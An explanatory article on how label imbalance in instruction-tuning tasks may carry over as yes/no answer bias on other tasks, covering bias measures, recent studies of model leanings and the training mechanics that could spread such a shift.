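# How instruction-tuned language models carry label biases from one task to similar tasks

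## What is label bias, and what would it mean for one task to pass it to another?

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on dozens or hundreds of tasks, each stated as a written instruction with an input and a correct output. For example, the instruction might be "Is this review positive or negative?", the input a review, and the correct output "positive". Before this stage, the model has only learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The aim is a model that can also follow instructions that were not in its training data. A task in the training data is a *source task*. A task that researchers keep out of the training data and use only for testing is a *target task*.

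Many of these are classification tasks, where the answer has to be one of a few fixed *label words*, such as "yes" or "no", "positive" or "negative", or "A", "B" or "C". Each dataset has a *label balance*, the share of its items that belong to each class. If 80% of the items in a source task have the answer "No", a model can learn both how to do the task and that "No" is usually right. A tendency to favor some answers before taking the input into account is called a *label prior*. It does little harm on the source task and may help. On another task, where "Yes" and "No" are equally common, it becomes *label bias*, a preference for some answers over others that the input does not justify.

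Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten language models on 279 classification tasks and found substantial label bias in every setting they tried. They point out that a small leaning can have a large effect. A model that gives "yes" an average probability of 55% and "no" 45% will answer "yes" every time if it puts "yes" slightly ahead on every item. The leaning should matter most on items where the input has little effect on the model's probabilities. The answer a biased model gives on those items is its *default answer*.

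Reif and Schwartz list several possible origins of a label prior: the choice of label words, the worked examples in the prompt, the wording of the inputs and the pretraining text. Part of the prior could also be *carry-over*, which the model learned on a source task and which then affects its answers on a target task.

### Two public training collections

Two projects from 2021 and 2022 were among the first large-scale studies of how instruction tuning generalises to new tasks. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks and wrote several differently worded prompts for each dataset. They trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 39 of the datasets. They kept four whole tasks out of training so that a good score on those tasks could not come from practice on another dataset for the same task.

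Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a much larger collection, *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Its 88 contributors wrote definitions and examples for the tasks. The researchers set aside 12 whole types, 154 tasks in all, for testing. For the English part, they trained their model, Tk-Instruct, on 757 tasks and tested it on 119 others.

Wang and colleagues used an automatic test to check that the labels of each new task were not heavily imbalanced, so the training tasks could still be moderately skewed. They balanced the labels of the test tasks. A model could therefore learn from skewed tasks and then be tested on balanced ones, where a label prior carried over from training would hurt its performance.

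Both models are old and small by 2026 standards, and developers now train their models much more after this stage. The collections remain useful because they are public, so anyone can count the labels. Developers also used them in later systems. Reif and Schwartz estimate that roughly 20% of Flan, a later collection of instruction data, came from Super-NaturalInstructions, and Meta first tuned its Llama-2 chat models on Flan. Those chat models still showed extensive label bias on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, some of which were probably in their training data. Reif and Schwartz suggest that later fine-tuning on other data may be the reason, which is close to a carry-over explanation, but they did not test it.

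### A skewed source and a balanced target

Four task types come up again and again in this subject, and all four can take "Yes" or "No" as the answer:

- *Answer verification* shows a question with a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is correct.
- *Yes/no question answering* poses a question that itself has a yes or no answer, such as "Can a penguin fly?"
- *Entailment* gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first.
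- *Paraphrase* gives two sentences and asks whether they mean the same.

Answer-verification tasks are easy to make from other material. *MultiRC*, a reading-comprehension dataset from the University of Pennsylvania, requires a separate judgement on each answer option instead of a choice of the best one. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, add a proposed answer to ordinary questions, so "What is 1+1?" becomes "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" For items whose correct answer is "No", they use a wrong answer written by GPT-4.

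Suppose someone does this with five-option questions and uses every option. Each question yields five items, one with the answer "Yes" and four with "No". If a model is instruction-tuned on these items, answer verification is the source task. The target is a paraphrase task with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" pairs.

| Role | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Source: answer verification | Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? Is the answer Venus? Answer Yes or No. | No |
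| Target: paraphrase | Sentence 1: The shop shuts at six on Sundays. Sentence 2: On Sundays the shop closes at six. Do these sentences mean the same? Answer Yes or No. | Yes |

A thousand questions give 5,000 source items, of which 4,000 have the answer "No". A model that always answered "No" would score 80% on the source and 50% on the target. Real carry-over would be less crude. A model might judge 800 of 1,000 sentence pairs correctly on their merits and be unsure about the other 200, half of which are true paraphrases. If it answers "No" to all 200, it gets 100 right and 100 wrong, and scores 90% overall. Guessing at random on the unsure pairs would give the same score on average, but the mistakes would be of both kinds. With the "No" bias, all the mistakes are missed paraphrases, which overall accuracy does not show.

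The ratio of one to four occurs in real data. The survey *Text-based Question Answering from Information Retrieval and Deep Neural Network Perspectives* (2020) describes a dataset of 14,944 questions, each with one correct answer and four deceptive ones. Some answer-checking data is far more lopsided. Microsoft's *WikiQA* (2015) pairs questions from Bing's search logs with sentences from Wikipedia, and only 1,473 of its 29,258 candidate sentences answer their question, which is about 5%, or about nineteen "No" items for every "Yes".

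WikiQA was also part of T0's training data. In five of its eleven training prompts, the task is to judge whether a proposed answer is right, and four of those five use "Yes" and "No" as label words; one of them ends "Is that a correct answer? Yes or no." T0 was therefore trained on a skewed verification task and tested on entailment, often with the same two label words. How much this mattered is unclear. Sanh and colleagues sampled datasets in proportion to their size, with a cap on the largest, so WikiQA made up a small part of the training data. They also set out to test whether T0 could do new tasks and handle new wording, not to measure the direction of its errors.

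Label balance also depends heavily on choices made by the people who build a dataset. *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection* (2020) reports that QNLI, another set of question-and-sentence pairs, has equal numbers of right and wrong pairs. When every question is instead paired with every sentence, right answers become very rare. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) reports that, with exhaustive pairing, about 1 in 50,000 WikiQA test pairs was positive, and about 1 in 200,000 in a paraphrase dataset of Quora questions. An experimenter studying carry-over can therefore change the label balance of a source task without changing the task itself.

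### The claim in three parts

The claim that label bias carries over to similar tasks has three parts, and evidence for one does not support the others.

1. The model learns the label balance of the source task, as well as how to do the task.
2. The resulting leaning affects its answers on a target task.
3. The leaning affects similar target tasks more than dissimilar ones.

Each part could fail on its own. A model that becomes very good at checking answers may rely so fully on the content of each item that the four-to-one ratio barely affects its output. Or it may learn the ratio but tie it to the source instruction, so that the bias appears with "Is the answer Venus?" but not with a pair of sentences about shop hours. The model may also come to favor "No" wherever "No" is an option. The bias would then spread, but similarity between the tasks would not matter beyond the shared word.

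Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* that a model can learn a prediction bias on one dataset and apply it to a different task, both within a subject area and across areas. They tuned copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on one dataset each and tested every copy on all the other datasets. For example, a copy tuned to detect toxic language labelled product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart "neutral" more often than a copy tuned on IMDB film reviews did.

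This supports the idea that something other than skill passes between tasks, but it only weakly supports the first part of the claim. The IMDB reviews are labeled only positive or negative, so that copy may have avoided "neutral" because the word was never an answer in its training, not because of how often each answer was right. To show that label *balance* carries over, an experiment has to vary the balance while keeping the label words fixed.

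### What counts as similar

The third part of the claim has no clear meaning without a definition of "similar", and there are at least three candidates. Two tasks may share label words, share an input format, or require the same skill. These similarities often occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice. The table compares some possible target tasks with the answer-verification source task.

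| Target task | Label words | Form of input | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, answered "Yes" or "No" | Same | Close: two texts and a question about how they relate | Different: comparing meanings |
| Paraphrase, answered "Duplicates" or "Not duplicates" | Different | Close | Different |
| Yes/no question answering | Same | Partly the same: a question, but no proposed answer | Close: knowing or working out the answer |
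| Entailment, answered "1" or "0" | Different | Close: two texts | Different: drawing an inference |
| Sentiment, answered "positive" or "negative" | Different | Different: one text | Different: judging tone |

If the bias is tied to the word "No", the results in the two paraphrase rows should differ, even though the task is the same in both. If it is tied to the skill, it should hurt performance on yes/no question answering more than in either paraphrase row.

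Researchers who build these collections have mostly grouped tasks by skill or format. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that sorting datasets into tasks is fuzzy, and they grouped theirs by format. They also defended keeping paraphrase in T0's training data while testing on entailment. They argued that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both, and that one of them had read through two entailment datasets and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. They added that, in earlier work, training on a paraphrase dataset had hurt later performance on an entailment dataset. This is a reasonable case that the skills differ, but it does not rule out carry-over, because a leaning towards "No" could pass between tasks that need quite different skills if it is attached to the word itself.

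Two studies suggest that models rely heavily on the labels listed in an instruction. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, deleted different parts of task definitions and found that performance dropped substantially only when they removed the description of the output, especially the label information. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained models on classification instructions stripped of everything except the list of allowed answers. Those models did almost as well as models trained on the full definitions. Neither group measured a label prior, but if models use the allowed answers more than any other part of an instruction, a bias could plausibly pass between tasks that share the same pair of answers.

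Similar subject matter is a poor guide to how tuning on one task will affect another. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, the untuned model scored 63.55% accuracy on Flipkart reviews. Tuning on Amazon reviews, which seem closely related, lowered this to 39.95%, while tuning on toxicity detection raised it to 83.90%. Accuracy reflects skill and output format as well as bias, but these results are still a reason not to decide in advance which tasks count as close.

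### When models check answers

A default answer is a problem in any classifier, but it matters more when people use a model to check something, because the model's whole output may be one of two words. Yu and colleagues point out that users often ask a model whether a solution or belief they already have is right. When the researchers gave such checks to several instruction-tuned models, the models were mostly right when they answered "Yes", but they missed many cases where "Yes" was correct. A "No" from such a model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Yu and colleagues trace this pattern to particular components inside the models, but their results do not link it to any source task.

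Grading has the same structure. A model that grades work compares a submitted answer with a reference and decides whether it passes, which is answer verification with some judgement of whether two wordings mean the same thing. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are correct and a bias towards "No" makes the grader reject one in ten of the correct ones, it rejects 90 correct answers. Using those grades to train another model would then penalise that model for being right. A bias towards "Yes" would instead make the grader accept incorrect answers. Research on carry-over is also vulnerable to this problem. Krishna and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to judge whether each output matched the correct answer, and they acknowledge that such a judge may have biases of its own.

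## How can a default answer be recognised and measured?

Accuracy can hide a default answer. WSC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, is one of the datasets that Sanh and colleagues held out of T0's training to test it. For each item, the model must say whether a pronoun in a sentence refers to a given noun. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, noticed that the answer is "No" for more than 60% of the items in the validation set. Answering "No" every time scores 63.46%, which is higher than the 11-billion-parameter T0 (61.45%) and slightly lower than a 3-billion-parameter version (65.10%).

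Ye and colleagues suggest that the uneven labels might explain why the larger model did worse, but accuracy alone cannot confirm this. In 1,000 items with the same label balance, about 635 have the answer "No" and 365 have the answer "Yes". A model that gets 585 of the "No" items and 30 of the "Yes" items right scores 61.5%, the same as a model that gets 390 and 225 right. The first model answers "No" to 92% of the items, while the second has almost no leaning. Finding out which one T0 resembles would require counting its right and wrong answers separately for each class.

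### Four measures from one table

The paraphrase example from the previous section is simpler, because its labels are balanced. The model answered "No" to every pair it was unsure about, so its 1,000 answers divide up like this:

| | Model answers "Yes" | Model answers "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True paraphrases | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Other pairs | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

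The *answer rate* is how often the model gives each answer, here 40% "Yes" and 60% "No". On a balanced test, a rate far from 50% may indicate a default answer. On a skewed test, the rate should be compared with the true share of each class. For example, a perfect model would answer "No" to about 63% of the WSC items.

*Recall* is the share of a class that the model labels correctly. It is 80% for the true paraphrases and 100% for the other pairs, a gap of 20 points. On a balanced test with two answers, the recall gap equals the difference between the two answer rates. On a skewed test, the recall gap is the better measure because it does not depend on how common each class is.

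Both of these measures use only the model's final answers. Reif and Schwartz's *BiasScore* uses the probabilities behind them. For each class, they average the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. They then average the results across classes, so that a common class does not count for more than a rare one. BiasScore is the distance between this overall average and an even split:

BiasScore = ½ × the sum over all answers of |average probability − 1/K|

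K is the number of possible answers. Suppose K is 2, and the model gives "Yes" an average probability of 0.70 on true paraphrases and 0.10 on the other pairs. Averaging these two figures gives 0.40 for "Yes", which leaves 0.60 for "No". Each is 0.10 away from the even split of 0.50, so BiasScore is 0.10.

Their other measure is the relative standard deviation of accuracy across classes, or *RSD*. It is the typical distance between the accuracy on each class and the overall accuracy, divided by the overall accuracy:

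RSD = √(average of (class accuracy − overall accuracy)²) ÷ overall accuracy

In the example, the class accuracies are 0.8 and 1.0 and the overall accuracy is 0.9, so RSD is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced yes/no test has an RSD of 1.

These measures have two weaknesses for studying carry-over. First, BiasScore and RSD are unsigned, so a model biased towards "Yes" can score the same as one biased towards "No". Carry-over has a predicted direction, so a test of it also needs a signed measure, such as recall on "Yes" minus recall on "No". Second, a gap in recall may not come from a label prior, because a model will also miss more true paraphrases if they are harder to recognise than unrelated sentences. One way to check is to reword the question so that the correct answer changes while the content stays the same.

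### A broad baseline from 2024

Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to their 279 tasks, using up to 1,000 items per task for accuracy and 32 separate items for BiasScore. "Yes" and "no" were the most common label words, each appearing in about 75 tasks. With zero or two worked examples in the prompt, every model had an average RSD of 0.6 or more, and models without instruction tuning had values around 0.9. On a balanced yes/no task with 50% accuracy, an RSD of 0.6 means recall of 80% for one label and 20% for the other, and an RSD of 0.9 means 95% and 5%. With eight examples, RSD fell to around 0.4, and further examples made little difference.

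Instruction tuning had opposite effects on the two measures. The table gives Reif and Schwartz's averages for three pairs of models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | RSD, base | RSD, tuned | BiasScore, base | BiasScore, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.690 | 0.417 | 0.077 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.546 | 0.397 | 0.088 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.064 | 0.085 |

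This is possible because RSD depends on which answer has the higher probability, while BiasScore depends on the size of the gap. A base model that gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.52 on every item has an RSD of 1 but a BiasScore of only 0.02. Suppose that after tuning it gets 90% of the "Yes" items and 70% of the "No" items right. Its RSD drops to 0.125. But it is also much more confident, and gives "Yes" an average probability of 0.90 on the "Yes" items and 0.32 on the "No" items. The overall average for "Yes" is now 0.61, so BiasScore rises to 0.11 even though the tuned model is far more useful.

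An experimenter who reported only one of these numbers could therefore conclude that tuning had reduced label bias or increased it, depending on the number chosen. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both. They add that a model with even recalls and a high BiasScore may have a hidden bias that would cause errors on harder items.

The measured bias also depends on the prompt. Reif and Schwartz tried five different sets of eight examples with the base version of Llama-2 7B. The average RSD was 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. The same model can therefore look nearly fair or badly biased, depending on the prompt. On 197 tasks with two possible answers, bias rose noticeably only when at least seven of the eight examples had the same label.

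They also looked at 18 tasks whose labels have no meaning of their own, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question. Bias was usually lower on these tasks but did not disappear, so a default answer does not have to be a meaningful word like "No". But tuned models given eight or more examples were often more biased on these tasks than on the full set.

### Which way newer models lean

None of these measurements can show which training task caused a bias. Reif and Schwartz compared models before and after tuning, but tuning changed many things at once. The newer studies below tested finished models and did not vary the training data. They show that biases exist, how large they are and which labels they favour.

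*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models on two balanced sets of yes/no questions. One set, from the COMPS dataset, covers general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other, from EWoK, gives a short context before each question. For example, given that Chao is making Yan's job easier, is Chao helping Yan? The paper measured bias as the number of "Yes" answers minus the number of "No" answers, divided by the number of questions. This score runs from −1 for a model that always answers "No" to +1 for one that always answers "Yes".

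Without examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards "Yes" on COMPS, and three of the four leaned towards "No" on EWoK. Adding two examples turned one family's slight "Yes" bias on COMPS into a "No" bias. The label words and the balance of the questions were the same throughout, so neither can explain the changes. These results count against the idea that a model has a fixed leaning towards "No" wherever it is an option. They also show that a single target task is not enough to establish the direction of a model's bias.

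In a later study, *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families on ten balanced datasets, mainly to try out a method of correcting the bias. They measured bias before correction as the distance between a model's answer rates and an even split, which is the BiasScore formula applied to final answers instead of probabilities. With an instruction and two examples in the prompt, all the models leaned moderately towards "No" on the yes/no questions. The examples were always one "No" followed by one "Yes", so the models were not simply repeating the more common or more recent label.

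On balanced yes/no questions, accuracy and this measure of bias together determine the recall for each answer. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% on bAbI, a set of short reading-comprehension questions, with a bias of 0.410, so it must have given one of the two answers about 91% of the time. Its recall was close to 100% for that answer and about 18% for the other. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.6% with a bias of 0.131. Its recalls were about 100% and 74%, so nearly all of its remaining mistakes were still in one direction.

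The bias was stronger on entailment questions, which had the answers "0" for entailment, "1" for neutral and "2" for contradiction. The models generally favored "1", although the two examples in the prompt had the answers "0" and "2". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2". The models could favor "1" because of the digit or because it stands for "neutral", the cautious choice for a model that is unsure. Answer rates cannot show which explanation is right. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the models spread their answers more evenly.

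For *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) wrote 14,320 short prompts about words such as "probably" and "might", including reversed versions of the questions. One prompt says that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that he might be there. The correct answer is "Yes". The reversed version asks whether it is false that he might be there, so the correct answer is "No". Other prompts contain an invalid inference, for example from "might" to "probably". For these, the correct answer is "No" when the question asks whether the conclusion is true and "Yes" when it asks whether the conclusion is false.

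They tested 29 models and subtracted accuracy on the items where "No" was correct from accuracy on those where "Yes" was correct. Fifteen models leaned towards "Yes" and fourteen towards "No". Some examples:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when "Yes" is correct | Accuracy when "No" is correct | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 94% | 10% | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 95% | 22% | +0.73 |
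| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 74% | 64% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 67% | 87% | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 57% | 82% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 46% | 80% | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 59% | 23% | 90% | −0.66 |

Overall accuracy does not always fall between the values in the two middle columns, because those columns weight valid and invalid inferences equally and the benchmark contains more valid ones.

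Hasan and colleagues call the lower of the two middle figures the *competence floor*. Guessing at random gives a floor of 50%, and always giving the same answer gives 0%. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. A low floor is a useful warning, but it can result from bias, lack of skill, or both. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no bias (+0.03), but its floor was 47% because it did little better than chance on everything.

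The direction of the bias was most consistent across models on easy items. On the step from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "Yes". On the invalid step from "might" to "probably", one of the two hardest types, 12 leaned towards "Yes" and 17 towards "No". Hasan and colleagues conclude that the content of these hard items did not push the models towards the same answer, so each model's own bias mostly decided its answer. This is the pattern expected if models fall back on a default answer when an item is hard.

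These results describe quick answers, because the researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off, or set it to its lowest level, wherever a model allowed this. The results also depend on how a question expresses a negative. When the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Yes" 23.5% of the time. With "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid", which have the same correct answers, it answered "Yes" 84.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, which may explain the model's answers. The bias runs in opposite directions for the two kinds of wording, so a test that used only one would give the wrong direction for the other.

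### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

A model may favour "yes" because of the verdict it expresses, the word itself, or its position, since it is often the first option in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possible causes in ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The study used 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so Huang could not calculate recall and instead looked for answers that contradicted each other.

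Huang first measured each model's opinion without asking a yes/no question. The model rated how acceptable an action and its alternative were, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Huang repeated this with 24 versions of the question. The model's *stance* is the average difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

Huang then asked about the same action twice, changing only one word, from "Do you APPROVE" to "Do you OPPOSE". A consistent model that answers "yes" to one question should answer "no" to the other. A model might answer "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and to the second 20% of the time. Its answers would then support the action 30% of the time when support means "yes", and 80% of the time when support means "no". The difference, 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, indicates a bias towards "no". A consistent model would show no difference, however often its answers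 supported the action.

The third step was to change the order of the options in the prompt from "yes or no" to "no or yes". With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had a pull of −0.91, close to the limit of −1. Huang's figures imply a pull of about −0.49 with "no" first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no" regardless of its position. Half the difference, −0.21, is the pull towards whichever option comes last.

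The word "yes" still carries the affirmative verdict, so Huang's last step was to replace the answers with letters, either "A" for yes and "B" for no or the reverse. Huang ran all eight combinations of approve or oppose, the two letter assignments and the two printed orders. Across the eight, each letter stands for "yes" half the time, each option comes first half the time, and a "yes" supports the action half the time. Averaging the results therefore cancels the effects of the letter, the position and the model's opinion, leaving a preference for giving the affirmative verdict, whatever that verdict supports.

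Two models with reasoning turned off gave opposite results:

| Pull | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the ordinary yes/no question | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to printed position | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Affirmative verdict, measured with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" but did not favour rejecting things. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary question but had the largest verdict preference in the study. The preference also appeared when Huang used numbers or symbols instead of letters. More reasoning reduced it from +0.42 to +0.22, but the total on the ordinary question barely changed, so the total alone would not have revealed the reduction.

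In a follow-up, Huang reversed the question by rewriting it completely, so that one version asked about the action and the other about its alternative. Luna's verdict preference fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer clearly different from zero. In the ordinary yes/no question, a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared where there had been almost none. Huang therefore limits the headline result to the reversal that changes one word. Separating the parts of a bias is an advance, but their sizes still depend on how the experimenter reverses the question.

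The general finding is firmer, since 139 of the 276 estimated pulls had 95% intervals that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about 14. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one significant pull larger than 0.05. However, the main analysis covered only 18 dilemmas, so the large number of trials gives precise results for those dilemmas rather than a broad sample of moral questions.

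The dilemmas also show where a default answer comes out. When a model had a clear opinion, it usually gave consistent answers to both versions of a question. The contradictions were concentrated on dilemmas where its stance was close to zero. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function σ that turns any number into a probability:

Probability of supporting the action = σ((stance ± m) ÷ s)

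Here m is the strength of the pull and s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. The sign before m depends on whether support means saying "yes" or "no". If m and s are both 0.2, the two probabilities at a stance of 0 are 73% and 27%, a difference of 46 points. At a stance of 0.8, they are 99% and 95%, a difference of only 4 points, so the same pull is harder to see when the model has a strong opinion.

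A small measured bias can therefore mean that the model has little bias or that the test items were too easy to reveal it. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from the word or its position, which is fairly good evidence that these pulls were weak. Gemini 3 Flash's total pull was also near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest two large pulls in opposite directions. A test for carry-over needs target items that leave the model unsure.

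## How could training on one task shift the answers on another?

A language model turns the instruction and the input into a long list of numbers, its *internal representation* of the prompt. Its last step, the *output layer*, holds another list of the same length for every word in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives each word a score. On a yes/no question, the gap between two of these scores is the log-odds of "Yes":

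log-odds of "Yes" = score of "Yes" − score of "No" = (y − n) · h

Here h is the representation, y and n are the lists for the two words, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the model gives almost no probability to other words, log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of "Yes", and log-odds of −1.39 mean a 20% chance.

Switching tasks changes h but not y or n. Answer verification and paraphrase therefore use the same y and n to produce their answers, so training on one task can change y and n for both.

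### Why skewed labels lower the score of "Yes"

Training gives the model a penalty on each item, the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It then adjusts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. For a yes/no item, the push on the log-odds of "Yes" has a simple form:

push = label − p

The label is 1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and 0 if it is "No", and p is the model's probability of "Yes". *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the update for a whole vocabulary, and it depends on the same gap between prediction and label.

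In the answer-verification task, 80% of the items have the answer "No". If a model starts at p = 0.5 on all of them, each "Yes" item pushes the log-odds up by 0.5 and each "No" item pushes them down by 0.5. Every five items give one push up and four down, so the average push is −0.3. More generally, the average push is the share of "Yes" labels minus the average predicted probability of "Yes", so it reaches zero when that probability averages 20%. A model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would then give "Yes" a probability of 20% on every item, a log-odds of log(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.39.

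*Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) notes that logistic regression, a standard statistical method that computes log-odds in the same way, has no overall error of this kind on its own training data when fitted by maximum likelihood. Language models only approximate this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that pretraining has not yet reached a minimum if rescaling the probabilities of a whole group of outputs would lower the loss.

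A perfect model would also answer "Yes" to 20% of these items, based on their content alone, so an average prediction of 20% does not prove that the model has a label prior. Carry-over depends on whether the model also learns a general shift towards "No" during training.

Smaller networks do learn such a shift early in training. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained simple linear networks and image classifiers from scratch. The networks first gave every input nearly the same output, which matched the average of the labels, and only later learned to tell the inputs apart. In the main experiments with linear networks, this early phase appeared only when the network had a bias term, an adjustable constant that does not depend on the input. The output layer described above has no such constant. But the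 early phase also appeared in networks without bias terms when the inputs had enough in common to play the same role. In the paper's equations, the pull towards the average label is stronger for inputs that resemble the average training input.

They did not test language models, which have already learned a great deal when instruction tuning begins and may pass through this phase quickly or skip it. If the shift forms, later training may not remove it. Once a model gives the correct answers a probability of 99%, each item pushes the log-odds by only 0.01, so a leftover shift does little harm on the source task.

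### How the push reaches another prompt

A source item with the answer "No" changes the output layer in two ways. It subtracts a small multiple of the item's representation from the list for "Yes", and it adds the same amount to the list for "No". The next time the model sees a target prompt, its log-odds have changed by

change = 2 × step size × (label − p) × (source representation · target representation)

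The middle term sets the direction of the shift, and the last term sets how much of it carries over to the target. If the two representations had nothing in common, the last term would be zero and the target would not change.

In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this formula for any pair of prompts and output words. It is an approximation for small steps. When they trained only the output layer, the formula's predictions matched the measured changes almost perfectly.

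They also measured how similar representations are across tasks. They ran about 5,000 pairs of positions from maths word problems and multiple-choice exam questions through models from several families. The similarities were mostly positive, even though the two kinds of text have little in common. If the similarity is positive, training on a "No" item lowers the log-odds of "Yes" on almost any prompt, and lowers them more on prompts that the model represents in a similar way. Training on four "No" items for every "Yes" item would then shift answers towards "No" across tasks.

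Training also changes the earlier layers, which produce the representation. The push travels back to them through the lists for the output words, so words with similar lists can move together. A push towards "No" might also raise "Incorrect" or "False". Ren and colleagues found some support for this indirect route when they used their formula to match English questions with their translations. The model's likely output words overlapped little between languages. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding the indirect route to the formula raised matching accuracy from 44.5% to 60.0% on the maths problems and from 48.8% to 62.5% on the exam questions. This is evidence that influence can pass between prompts with different output words, but it is not about yes/no answers in particular. Their approximation of this route predicted the direction of changes poorly at the start of fine-tuning and much better after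 about 100 updates.

A fine-tuned model can add much the same vector to its internal representation whatever the input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B on several narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option or always the safe one. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then compared what the added weights contributed at 40 positions in two texts, one from the training data and one about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions almost always lay along the same line, although the comparison did not distinguish between opposite directions along it. If training on a skewed task added a constant vector of this kind, and part of it pointed from "Yes" towards "No", it would shift the answers to every yes/no question.

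Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether such constant shifts help or hurt. They trained three small models on documents about invented facts, measured the average change in the models' representations of unrelated web text, and then removed that average change. All three models became worse at predicting the training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear because its representations had changed too much overall. Carry-over requires a shift that helps on the source task and hurts elsewhere, but the shift in this experiment concerned the topic of the documents, not the balance of their labels.

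### What could confine the shift to its own task

The same formula shows how a model could limit the shift to the task it was trained on. The instruction is part of the prompt, so it affects the representation. If training used "Is the answer Venus?" and the representation of "Do these sentences mean the same?" is very different, most of the shift will be limited to the first question.

Ren and colleagues tested whether training on one task changes the format of responses on another. They trained three models on 50,000 maths problems with worked solutions, then gave them multiple-choice questions with an instruction to return only a letter. Many answers now contained a worked solution instead. In a second run, they changed the prompt format in the training data to "Problem" and "Result", but kept "Question" and "Answer" for one of the tests. The table shows the share of answers that did not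 follow the instruction.

| Model | Before training | Standard training, "Question/Answer" test | "Problem/Result" training, "Question/Answer" test | "Problem/Result" training, "Problem/Result" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11.4% | 63.7% | 31.5% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9% | 88.1% | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

The models learned the maths about equally well in both runs. For the two larger models, changing two words in the prompt stopped much of the new habit from carrying over to the other format. For the smallest model, the change made almost no difference.

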